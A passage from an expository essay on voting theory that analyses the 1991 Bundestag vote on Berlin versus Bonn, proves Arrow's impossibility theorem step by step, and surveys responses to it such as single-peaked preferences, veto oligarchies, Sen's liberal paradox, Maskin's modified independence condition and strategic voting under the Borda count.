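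On 20 June the Bundestag voted first on the compromise, which got 147 votes, with 489 against and 18 abstentions, according to Blätter's *Dokumente zur „Hauptstadt-Debatte"*. According to the Bundestag's own account, members then rejected a second motion, on keeping parliament able to function, and were due to choose among the three remaining motions on a single voting card. Before that vote, Gregor Gysi of the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, withdrew his separate motion for Berlin. That left one motion for each city, and Berlin won by 338 to 320.

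The withdrawal mattered because the vote was so close. bpb's *Abstimmung über den Parlaments- und Regierungssitz, 20. Juni 1991* (2011) shows that 17 PDS members voted for Berlin. If all of them had voted for Gysi's motion instead, the main Berlin motion would have led Bonn by only 321 to 320, and neither would have had a majority. The same source shows that members from the old western states preferred Bonn by 291 to 214, while those from the new eastern states preferred Berlin by 124 to 29.

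In *The Fatal Vote* (1993), the economist Wolfgang Leininger reconstructed what the outcome would have been under other procedures. This requires knowing how every member ranked the three options, which the ballots reveal only in part. The last vote shows which city each member preferred. If members voted sincerely, the first vote shows which of them ranked the compromise first. Neither vote shows whether the other members ranked it second or third.

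The gap leaves room for very different answers. Treat the 658 valid votes in the final round as one electorate, and assume that the 147 votes for the compromise were sincere first choices. The other 511 members might all have ranked it second, as a tolerable middle course. Or they might all have ranked it last, because they thought that parliament and government must not be in different cities. These extremes give the following winners:

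| Procedure | If the other 511 ranked the compromise second | If they ranked it last |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Berlin | Berlin |
| Plurality | Berlin or Bonn | Berlin or Bonn |
| Pairwise majority | Compromise, almost certainly | Berlin |
| Borda count | Compromise | Berlin |

Instant runoff elects Berlin in both cases, because it removes the compromise and repeats the final vote. The result under plurality depends on how the compromise's 147 supporters divided between the cities. If at least 83 of them preferred Berlin, Bonn had more first choices than Berlin and would have won. Members voted by name, so that number can be found from the roll calls.

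They do not show how the pairwise contests would have gone. To beat either city, the compromise needed 183 votes beyond its own supporters. If those supporters divided evenly between the cities, it would have beaten Berlin with the backing of about three quarters of the members who put Bonn first, and Bonn with about seven tenths of those who put Berlin first. If it had that much support against both cities, the Bundestag began by rejecting the Condorcet winner, just as the department of eleven would have done by voting on C first.

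The lopsided first vote is some evidence against this. Bonn's supporters could have joined the compromise's backers to pass it and kept at least the government in Bonn. If most of them preferred that to losing everything to Berlin, and had foreseen the defeat, they had good reason to vote for it. But the final margin was only 18 votes, and many of them may have expected to win. They may have voted against the compromise because they strongly opposed dividing the two institutions, or merely because they liked Bonn's chances. Leininger's reconstruction depends on choosing between such explanations, so its results for other procedures are less certain than the Bundestag's recorded vote of 338 to 320.

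## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Every procedure described so far goes wrong on some set of ballots. Arrow's theorem limits the search for a better one, because it applies to every procedure that works from rankings, including those not yet invented.

Arrow fixed the options and the voters and let only the voters' rankings vary. Real elections have new candidates and voters each time, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't avoid the theorem. If no good procedure exists for even one fixed set of candidates and voters, there is presumably none that a country could use in every election.

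### The five conditions

Rᵢ is the ranking of voter i. x Rᵢ y means voter i puts x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y means voter i puts x strictly higher. The procedure f turns the n voters' rankings into a group result R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ), and x P y means the group puts x strictly higher than y. Primes mark a second profile and its group result, as in R′ᵢ and R′.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
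|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure gives a result for every possible profile. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of n rankings. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | For all x, y and z, x R y or y R x (or both); and if x R y and y R z, then x R z. |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter ranks x above y, so does the group. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. |
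| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences the group always shares. | There is no i such that, for every profile and all x and y, x Pᵢ y implies x P y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The group ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. | If Rᵢ and R′ᵢ agree on x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree on x and y. |

Unrestricted domain requires the procedure to give a result for every possible combination of voters' rankings of a given set of options. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations, or profiles. Arrow built social ordering into his definition of a procedure. Later writers usually list it as a separate condition, which makes it easier to ask what happens without it.

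Non-dictatorship is much weaker than May's requirement that a rule treat voters equally. If a company gives one shareholder ten votes and twenty others one vote each, its voting rule is unequal but not a dictatorship, because the twenty can outvote the one.

Arrow's theorem is that if there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no procedure meets all five conditions. Equivalently, any procedure that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship has a dictator. With only two options, pairwise majority meets all five conditions whenever there is more than one voter.

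Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgements, not as self-evident truths like the axioms of geometry, and he accepted that imposing all of them is sometimes undesirable.

### One pair of options on two days

IIA is the hardest condition to grasp, and an example helps. Suppose three voters rank A, B and C on Monday, change their minds about B overnight, and vote again on Tuesday:

| Voter | Monday | Tuesday | Preference between A and C |
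|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | A on both days |
| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C on both days |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C on both days |

Nobody has changed their mind about A and C, so IIA requires the group to rank those two the same way on both days. Pairwise majority does this, putting C above A by 2 to 1 each time. The Borda count violates IIA because A and C tie on Monday, when each option gets 3 points, but C finishes above A on Tuesday, when B gets 4 points, C gets 3 and A gets 2.

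The change comes entirely from voter 1. On Monday she put B between A and C, which gave A a two-point lead over C on her ballot. On Tuesday she moved B to the top, which cut that lead to one point. The other two voters rank C immediately above A on both days, so each gives C a one-point lead. The Borda count therefore uses B's position as evidence about A and C, which IIA forbids. The main dispute about IIA is whether a group should use such evidence.

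The same three options are available on both days, so IIA does not cover what happens when a candidate withdraws, although people often confuse the two. Scholars still disagree about whether Arrow confused them himself. He illustrated IIA with a candidate's death after the poll, which changes the list of candidates but not the voters' preferences.

### Which condition each rule breaks

Each familiar voting rule must break at least one of the five conditions. For instant runoff, suppose the group ranks options by how late they are eliminated, and options tied for elimination are eliminated together.

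| Procedure | What it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | Social ordering | Monday's ballots produce a cycle. |
| Borda count | IIA | A and C tie on Monday but not on Tuesday. |
| Plurality | IIA and weak Pareto | A and C tie on Monday but not on Tuesday. If everyone votes A, B, C, then B and C tie with no first places. |
| Instant runoff | IIA and weak Pareto | The same examples as for plurality. |
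| Copy voter 1's ranking | Non-dictatorship | Voter 1 always gets her way. |
| Rank the options alphabetically | Weak Pareto | A finishes above B even if everyone prefers B. |
| Pairwise majority, with no result if the majorities don't form a ranking | Unrestricted domain | Monday's ballots get no result. |

Rules such as copying one voter or using the alphabet show that none of the five conditions is redundant, even though nobody would recommend using them. If a group drops any one condition, some procedure meets the other four.

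The first and last rows describe the same weakness of majority rule in two ways, and the theorem is the same under either description. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) uses the second, treating a profile that leads to a cycle as one that the procedure cannot handle.

### An option that everyone ranks first or last

Arrow's proof identifies a voter who can decide one pair of options, then shows that this voter decides every pair. *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a shorter proof that follows a single option as voters move it from the bottom of their ballots to the top. It assumes that a procedure meets unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and IIA, and shows in four steps that one voter must be a dictator.

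Let B be any option. The first step is to show that if every voter ranks B either alone in first place or alone in last place, the group must also rank B alone in first or last place, even if the voters are evenly split between the two.

Suppose instead that B ends up somewhere in between. Then there are two other options, A and C, such that the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. This includes the case in which B ties with one of them. Now let every voter who doesn't already rank C above A move C to just above A. With four voters, the ballots might change like this:

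| Voter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 3 | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| 4 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

Because B is at one end of every ballot, nobody has to move C past B to do this. Every voter still ranks A against B, and B against C, as before. By IIA, the group still ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Since the group result is a ranking, it must put A at least as high as C.

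But every voter now ranks C above A, so weak Pareto requires the group to put C above A. This is a contradiction, so B cannot be in between.

### The voter who lifts B

Now suppose every voter ranks B last. By weak Pareto, the group ranks B last too. Starting with voter 1, each voter in turn moves B from the bottom of their ballot to the top and changes nothing else. After each move, every voter still ranks B either first or last, so by the first step the group does too. Once every voter has moved B to the top, the group ranks B first, by weak Pareto.

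At some point, then, one voter's move must lift B from last place to first in the group ranking, with no stops on the way. This step needs a finite number of voters, so that they can take turns until everyone has moved. Suppose there are five voters and the group ranking changes when voter 3 moves. Call the ballots just before this move profile I and those just after it profile II:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Group |
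|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile I | B first | B first | B last | B last | B last | B last |
| Profile II | B first | B first | B first | B last | B last | B first |

Geanakoplos calls such a voter "extremely pivotal". Somebody has to cast the vote that tips a close election, but the next step shows that voter 3 has much more influence than that.

### Pairs that do not include B

Take any two other options, A and C, and suppose voter 3 prefers A to C. The claim is that the group must rank A above C, whatever the other four voters think. In the hardest case all four of them prefer C. Arrange the ballots as follows, and call this profile III:

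| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | B | A | C | C | A |
| Second | C | C | B | A | A | B |
| Third | A | A | C | B | B | C |

The group's ranking follows from two comparisons with the earlier profiles:

- Voters 1 and 2 rank B above A, and the other three rank A above B. Every voter ranked these two options the same way in profile I, where the group put B last. By IIA, the group must therefore rank A above B here as well.
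- Voters 1, 2 and 3 rank B above C, and the other two rank C above B. Every voter ranked these two the same way in profile II, where the group put B first. By IIA, the group must rank B above C.

Since the result is a ranking, A must be above C, although four voters out of five prefer C.

Neither comparison depends on how the other four voters rank A and C, so they could rank these two in any order, or tie them, without changing the result. In any profile where voter 3 prefers A to C, the voters can move B to the positions shown without changing how they rank A and C, and by IIA this can't affect the group's ranking of those two. So the group always ranks A above C when voter 3 does. Swapping A and C in the argument shows that the group ranks C above A when she does, and the same argument works for every pair of options that doesn't include B.

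Under pairwise majority, voter 3 does not become a dictator, because the majorities form a cycle. This rule also lifts B to the top when the third of five voters moves, and in profile III it puts A above B and B above C, each by 3 to 2. But it then puts C above A by 4 to 1.

### Pairs that include B

We still have to show that voter 3 also decides between B and any other option, say A. Repeating the argument with C in the role of B shows that some voter decides every pair without C, including A and B, but we haven't yet shown that this is voter 3.

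The group ranks B last in profile I and first in profile II, so its order of A and B reverses. Only voter 3 changed her ballot between the two profiles. If anyone else decided between A and B, that person's preference would have stayed the same, and so would the group's. So voter 3 must be the one who decides between them.

The same reasoning works for B and every other option. The group therefore shares all of voter 3's strict preferences, which makes her a dictator and completes the proof. Having the voters take turns in a different order would lead to the same person, because two voters with opposite preferences can't both get their way.

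The University of Pennsylvania's *Notes on Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* work through the same proof with five options and six voters and write out every ballot.

### Why the conditions clash

A ranking of three options, leaving ties aside, amounts to answers to three questions: is A above B, is B above C, and is C above A? There are eight ways to answer yes or no to all three. Six of them are the six possible rankings. The other two, all yes and all no, are cycles. On Monday's ballots, the answers are:

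| | Is A above B? | Is B above C? | Is C above A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (A, B, C) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 (B, C, A) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 3 (C, A, B) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose voters rank three options without ties, and a table records whether each voter prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, with one column for each question. Each voter gives at least one yes and one no, because the answers come from a single ranking of all three options. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the group to decide each question using only the answers in that column. The group's three results must also form a ranking, so if the first two are yes, the third must be no. But the answers in the third column don't show how the group decided the first two questions.

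Copying a single voter solves this problem because her three answers are already consistent. Ignoring the voters and using a fixed order also solves it but violates weak Pareto. The Borda count avoids a cycle by using each voter's whole ballot, so the group's answer to one question can depend on how people answered the others, which violates IIA.

Cycles are not contradictory in themselves. Livson and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. These rules work for a game, and the cycle becomes a problem only when someone has to rank the three options from best to worst.

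### From Condorcet's paradox to every other rule

Condorcet found a profile on which majority rule produces a cycle. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) proves that the same can happen under any rule that decides pairs separately, respects unanimity and has no dictator, by constructing a profile on which that rule cycles. For simplicity, the proof assumes that voters don't rank options as tied.

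With three voters and three alternatives, one can check every procedure. There are 216 profiles, and the group could give any of six rankings to each, so there are 6²¹⁶ possible procedures, a number with 169 digits. IIA and weak Pareto reduce these to eight.

Suppose voter 1 is alone in preferring A to B, and the group sides with her. Suppose also that she ranks the options A, B, C while the others rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so the group does too. The group must then rank A above C, although voter 1 is again alone in that preference. Repeating the step with other pairs shows that a voter who prevails alone on one pair prevails alone on every pair, unless the rule produces a cycle. IIA alone would let a group apply different standards to different pairs, such as a simple majority for one and near-unanimity for another, but together with IIA, the other conditions rule this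 out.

A rule for three voters therefore has only three questions left to settle: whether voter 1 prevails when the other two disagree with her, and likewise for voters 2 and 3. Three yes-or-no questions give eight rules:

| Who prevails when alone | Number of rules | What the rule does | Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 that cause a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | Follows the majority | A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B |
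| One voter | 3 | Follows that voter | None |
| Two voters | 3 | Opposes the remaining voter unless all three agree | If voters 2 and 3 prevail: C, B, A; B, C, A; C, A, B |
| Everybody | 1 | Follows the minority unless all three agree | A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B |

Only the three dictatorships never produce a cycle.

The general proof works with groups of voters instead of individuals. A group is "winning" if it prevails whenever all its members prefer one option to another and everyone else has the opposite preference. One side prevails in any such split, because these conditions also rule out a tie between two options when no voter ranks them equally. The next step is to take a winning group that would stop winning if any of its members left.

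Suppose this group has at least two members. Divide it into Reds and Blues, and call everyone else the Greens. There must be some Greens, since otherwise either the Reds or the Blues would win without the other. Give them these rankings:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | A | B | C |
| Greens | B | C | A |
| Blues | C | A | B |

The Reds and Blues together prefer A to B, and they are a winning group, so A finishes above B. Only the Blues prefer C to B, and they can't win without the Reds, so B finishes above C. Only the Reds prefer A to C, and they can't win without the Blues, so C finishes above A. This is Condorcet's cycle, with three blocs of voters in place of his three individuals. The argument holds however large the blocs are and however the rule weighs their votes.

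If the winning group has only one member and she is not a dictator, the collective choice must sometimes go against her, so another winning group doesn't include her. Suppose she ranks the options C, A, B, the other group ranks them B, C, A, and everyone else ranks them C, B, A. She makes A beat B, the other group makes B beat C, and everybody prefers C to A, which again makes a cycle.

Having more than three options doesn't avoid the problem, because voters can disagree about three of them and agree about the rest. But a cycle among three of four options could still leave the fourth as a clear winner. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends D'Antoni's method to ballots with ties and proves that there is always some profile that produces a cycle through every option, so that none can be ranked first.

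### Common misreadings

A procedure fails a condition if it violates that condition for even one possible profile, and the theorem does not show how often violations occur. In a 2012 interview, which the San Diego Free Press (2017) quoted, Arrow said, "We're not saying you're always getting a violation of these rules." He suggested applying different methods to actual elections to find out which violates the conditions least.

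A critic can't identify a violation of IIA from one election's ballots alone, because the condition compares the results of two profiles. The critic also has to work out what the procedure would have done if people had voted differently.

Arrow's theorem does not imply that all voting procedures are equally bad. The Borda count and the dictatorship of voter 1 each break only one of the five conditions, but most people would readily choose the Borda count. The number of conditions a rule breaks does not measure how often it breaks them or how much harm this does.

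Fairness is not one of Arrow's conditions, and people can disagree about whether a fair procedure must satisfy all five. Popular accounts nevertheless often present the theorem as a result about fairness. *Vote of no confidence* (McKenna, 2008) quotes the writer William Poundstone, who says the theorem asserts that "no voting system is going to be fair" and has caused decades of despair. In the same article, Arrow summarizes his result more modestly: "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." The theorem also doesn't apply directly to range voting, which uses scores instead of rankings.

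Arrow did not assume equal treatment of voters or of candidates, though McKenna also lists both among Arrow's requirements. Assuming them would have weakened the theorem, because it would then leave open whether unequal voting weights, or a built-in advantage for the status quo, could solve the problem.

### What a dictator is

In Arrow's theorem, a dictator is a voter for whom the following always holds: if they strictly prefer one option to another, so does the group. The definition doesn't specify why the preferences match, so a dictator need not give orders. When the dictator is indifferent between two options, the other voters can still decide between them.

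The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Zelig, from Woody Allen's 1983 film, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is closest. He sits on a committee of three that decides by pairwise majority. Whenever he prefers x to y, so does the person next to him, so x gets at least two of the three votes and wins. The group therefore shares all of Zelig's strict preferences, and he meets the definition of a dictator even though he only follows others and the committee decides democratically.

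The example works because the committee never faces a profile in which Zelig stands alone against both other members. With three options, those two members can each have any of 13 rankings, and Zelig can copy either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* counts 13 × 13 × 2 = 338 possibilities. This counts some profiles twice, because it makes no difference whom Zelig copies when the other two agree. They can agree in 13 ways, so there are 338 − 13 = 325 distinct profiles, out of 2,197.

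Arrow's theorem requires a result for every profile, including those in which the dictator disagrees with everybody else, and the group's ranking must follow the dictator's there too. Voter 3 in the proof therefore does not just adapt her preferences to the group's. In profile III, the group ranks A above C as she does, although all four other voters prefer C to A. If she changed her mind about A and C, the group's ranking of them would change too.

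## What is gained and lost by dropping each of Arrow's conditions

A group that won't accept a dictator has to give up one of Arrow's other four conditions or ask its voters for more information than a ranking. Theorists at first read the theorem as purely negative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most now study the trade-offs it forces. Giving up one condition leads to majority voting, another to a system of vetoes, and another to the Borda count.

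### Preferences that fit on a line

Arrow required an unrestricted domain because a group picks its procedure before it knows what its members want. But he agreed that a procedure need not handle preferences that cannot arise, and a group can sometimes rule some out in advance. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, nobody will rank a smaller slice for themselves above a larger one.

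Duncan Black found the best-known restriction in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if there is some way to line up the options so that every voter has a favourite and likes the others less and less as they get further from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing a temperature for their shared porridge:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
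|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | Hot | Warm | Cold |
| Mama | Cold | Warm | Hot |
| Baby | Warm | Hot | Cold |

Warm beats hot with the votes of Mama and Baby, and beats cold with those of Papa and Baby. Hot also beats cold by 2 to 1, so the group ranking is warm, hot, cold. The winner is the favourite of Baby, who is the median voter because one bear's favourite is hotter than Baby's and the other's is colder.

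Black proved that this works for any odd number of voters. The median voter and everyone who wants the porridge colder form a majority that prefers the median voter's favourite to any hotter option, and the same reasoning applies to colder options. The rest of the ranking can't contain a cycle either. Given any three options on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last, so anyone who prefers the left-hand option to the middle one must rank them left, middle, right. If a majority does so, the group ranks them that way too. The same goes for the right-hand option. If neither has a majority over the middle one, the middle one beats both.

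On profiles like these, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's other conditions, provided that no voter is always the median. With an even number of voters, ties can prevent the majority results from forming a consistent ranking. Suppose one voter ranks the options C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A, so that both rankings fit the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin solved this problem by adding a "phantom" voter, a fixed ballot that fits the same line and belongs to nobody.

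The drawback is that the group has to be right in assuming that its members' preferences fit the line. Suppose Baby's second choice is cold rather than hot, which still fits the line, but Mama prefers hot porridge to warm. Papa now ranks the options hot, warm, cold; Baby ranks them warm, cold, hot; and Mama ranks them cold, hot, warm. Majorities prefer hot to warm, warm to cold, and cold to hot, so one voter who doesn't fit the line is enough to create a cycle. The options must also lie on a single line. The three members choosing a hangar site each had a favourite spot and disliked distance from it, but on a two-dimensional map a series of majority votes could still lead them almost anywhere.

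### Whether discussion helps

Voters who don't start with single-peaked preferences might acquire them by talking. They can still disagree about which option is best, as long as they agree on what the disagreement is about. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) give the example of people who discuss energy and come to see coal as cheap but dirty, wind as clean but expensive, and natural gas as in between. Those who care most about the environment then rank wind first and coal last, those who care most about cost do the opposite, and nobody ranks gas last.

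They tested the idea on nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked between three and five options before and after, on thirteen issues in all. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded what share of them it fitted. On average this share rose by about ten percentage points, but the rise depended on how much attention the issue had already received:

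| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average change in the share |
|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing around New Haven) | 7 | +14.1 points |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply in Texas) | 3 | +11.6 points |
| High (the British monarchy, an Australian republic, New Haven's airport) | 3 | −0.6 points |

The share rose by 14.7 points among participants who knew relatively more about the issue by the end of the weekend, and by 5.2 points among the rest. This suggests that people were learning and not just copying a party line. Agreement about the best option fell slightly on average.

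These results support the theory, though the groups remained far from single-peaked. On the seven low-attention issues, the average share rose from 48.6% to about 63%. A group can avoid a cycle without being fully single-peaked, and in simulations by List and colleagues, a Condorcet winner became more likely as the share rose.

The high-attention issues are harder to interpret. List and colleagues expected little change there because years of public argument should already have made preferences more single-peaked, and the share did begin at 75.1%. But these issues had only three options each. With three options and no ties, the option with the fewest last-place rankings is ranked last by at most a third of voters, so a line with that option in the middle fits at least two thirds. With four options the minimum is only one third. Measured from these minimums, the high-attention issues began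 about a quarter of the way to full single-peakedness. The low-attention issues, which all had four options, were nearly as far along, so years of public argument seem to have achieved rather little.

### Vetoes in place of a ranking

Social ordering requires the group's preferences to form a ranking. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that consistent preferences are a mark of a rational person, and that Arrow had no reason to expect them of a group. In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow gave a different justification, which is that if a group has a ranking, its choice does not depend on the order in which it compares the options.

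Charles Plott developed the idea of path independence in 1973. Suppose a group divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the winners. Its choice is path independent if it ends up with the same option however it divides them. Majority voting fails this test when majority preferences form a cycle, because the order of the votes then decides the winner. Arrow's answer therefore rests on the danger that whoever divides up the options will decide the result, and doesn't depend on treating the group as a person.

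Plott also noticed that path independence doesn't require a full ranking, because only the group's strict preferences must be transitive, not its ties. Individuals have intransitive ties too. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between no sugar and half a spoonful, or between half a spoonful and a whole one, and still prefer no sugar to a whole spoonful. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed escaping Arrow's theorem by allowing such ties.

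This allows new procedures. Amartya Sen found one that puts x above y if somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, and treats every other pair as a tie. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B, the group puts A above B, and C ties with both. Sen remarked that few people would find his rule attractive.

Allan Gibbard showed that no procedure is much better. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, proves that if ties need not be transitive, every procedure that meets the other conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy". A fixed set of voters gets its way whenever its members all agree, and any disagreement among them produces a tie. The name recalls the old Polish parliament, where a single member could block a decision. Weymark (2014), in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*, explains that Gibbard wrote up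 his findings for a graduate seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls ran at Harvard in 1968–69. He wrote a second paper a year later, and neither was published until 2014.

In a club of 100 members, the oligarchy might include everybody. Then 99 members can't put x above y if the other one prefers y. The oligarchy might instead have three members, who overrule the other 97 whenever all three agree. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. The group can choose how widely to share the vetoes, but wider sharing means more deadlock.

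### Unanimity against private choices

Arrow thought nobody could dispute weak Pareto without "systematically denying people whatever they want". Sen disputed it in 1970, arguing that it can conflict with letting people decide their own private affairs. In his example, a prude and a lewd person have preferences about which of them, if either, reads a risqué novel. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other enjoy it. The lewd person's first choice is for the prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he considers a waste.

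If each person may decide whether he reads the book, the prude's choice puts "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it", and the lewd one's choice puts "the lewd one reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd one reads it". Respecting both their liberty and their unanimous preference produces a cycle, so one of the two must be dropped.

Sen's example is a good reason not to treat weak Pareto as indispensable, but dropping it does little to solve Arrow's problem. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that if every option can finish above every other on some profile, the only procedures that meet the remaining conditions, apart from dictatorships, reverse one voter's ranking. Dropping non-dictatorship allows one person to decide for everyone. A group can reasonably let the cook choose dinner, for example, but it is then no longer combining its members' preferences.

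### Which alternatives are irrelevant

Most of the argument about Arrow's theorem concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Arrow used the example of a candidate who dies after the poll to argue that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. Bengt Hansson replied in 1973 that this example supports a different condition. If the group recounts the ballots without the dead candidate, opinions about that candidate don't affect even the Borda count result, yet the Borda count violates IIA. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later defended Arrow against the charge that he had confused the two conditions.

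Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, separates two requirements that Arrow had combined. The first is that the choice must not depend on preferences about unavailable options. The second, which he calls fixity, is that the choice must follow the same group ranking whatever options are available. A Borda count redone with only the available options meets the first requirement but not the second. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, it chooses B from the full list but A once C is removed. Gibbard argued that Arrow's case for the first requirement undercuts the second, because if opinions about C stop mattering when C is unavailable, they may well matter while it is available.

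In 1963 Arrow added the argument that a group can observe how people choose among the options on offer, but not how they feel about options they will never have. Hansson answered that this justifies ignoring only unavailable options, while IIA also makes the group ignore available ones. The political scientist Gerry Mackie illustrated the point in 2003 with the 2000 American presidential election. To decide whether voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, nobody needs to ask what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose standing with voters was as easy to observe as Bush's or Gore's.

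IIA can prevent a group from considering fairness. In an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. One might call this division fair if neither would rather have the other's basket. Suppose somebody proposes moving one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Ann will always favour this and Bob will always oppose it, so IIA requires the group to give the same verdict whatever their tastes. Yet whether either division is fair depends on their tastes, because these determine whether Ann or Bob envies the other.

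Hansson and Mackie have good answers to both of Arrow's arguments, but those answers don't resolve the worry about spoilers that makes IIA attractive to many people.

### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, tries to keep the protection against spoilers while letting in evidence about how strongly voters feel. His modified IIA compares two profiles and two options, x and y. Suppose that every voter

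- ranks x and y in the same order in both profiles, and
- places the same number of other options between x and y in both profiles.

Then the group must rank x and y the same way in both. Arrow's condition omits the second requirement, so it constrains the group in more cases.

The number of options a voter ranks between x and y matters because it is a clue to how strongly she prefers one to the other. Suppose she values three options at 10, 7 and 1, but an observer doesn't know which option has which value. If z lies between x and y on her ballot, the gap between x and y is 9. Otherwise it is 3 or 6. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when z lies between them, as long as the observer has no prior reason to distinguish the options.

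Modified IIA still rules out plurality. In Maskin's example, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio from first to last, Kasich would win with 60% of the first-place votes. Nobody would have changed their order of Kasich and Trump or put anyone between them, so modified IIA requires the group's order of the two to stay the same. Instant runoff violates the condition in a similar example.

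Maskin's theorem shows that the Borda count is the only procedure that meets a certain set of conditions when a very large electorate is modelled as a continuum. The procedure must satisfy unrestricted domain and modified IIA, treat voters equally, treat options equally and respond positively to changes of vote. It must also be continuous, so that a group ranking can't flip at an isolated profile, and consistent, so that if separate groups of voters all produce the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking also comes top when they vote together.

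The three-voter cycle explains why the points are equally spaced. If a third of the electorate votes A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, equal treatment forces a tie. Two thirds of the voters place A one step above B, and one third place B two steps above A. For these to balance, a two-step lead must count twice as much as a one-step lead.

The theorem requires consistency when there are only three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs three-candidate rules that meet modified IIA and other sensible conditions but are far from the Borda count. For four or more candidates, Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves a stronger result. With any finite number of voters, modified IIA, unrestricted domain and equal treatment of voters and options leave only the Borda count, its reverse,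 and a permanent tie. Weak Pareto then eliminates the last two.

Whether the Borda count avoids spoilers depends on how "spoiler" is defined. In another of Maskin's examples, 45 voters rank the options A, C, B and 55 rank them B, A, C. A wins the Borda count with 145 points, against 110 for B and 45 for C. Without C, B would beat A by 55 to 45, so C is a spoiler in the ordinary sense. Maskin counts only candidates who take first-place votes from someone else, and C has no first-place votes. He regards C's position in the rankings as evidence that the 45 care more about the choice between A and B than the 55 do. That inference is reasonable if nobody arranged the list of options, but poor if A's supporters nominated C to push B down the rankings.

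### The price in strategic voting

Voters can also push an option down by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three voters rank four options ABCD, BACD and BACD. The Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last, so B beats A by 8 to 7. If the first voter moves B to last place and votes ACDB, B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7. The result changes even though no voter has changed the order of A and B, so this also violates IIA. Borda is said to have replied indignantly to such objections that he intended his scheme for honest people.

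The other two voters might retaliate by voting BCDA. A and D would then get 3 points each, and B and C would tie for first with 6 each, even though all three voters prefer both A and B to C.

A voter may even gain by inventing a preference. In an example from *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026), a committee uses the Borda count to send two of three proposals to a final round, breaking ties alphabetically. One member ranks the proposals B, C, A and another ranks them C, A, B. The third thinks A and B are equally good and C is worse. If he reports this, B and C advance. If he pretends to prefer A to B, all three proposals tie, so A and B advance, an outcome he prefers.

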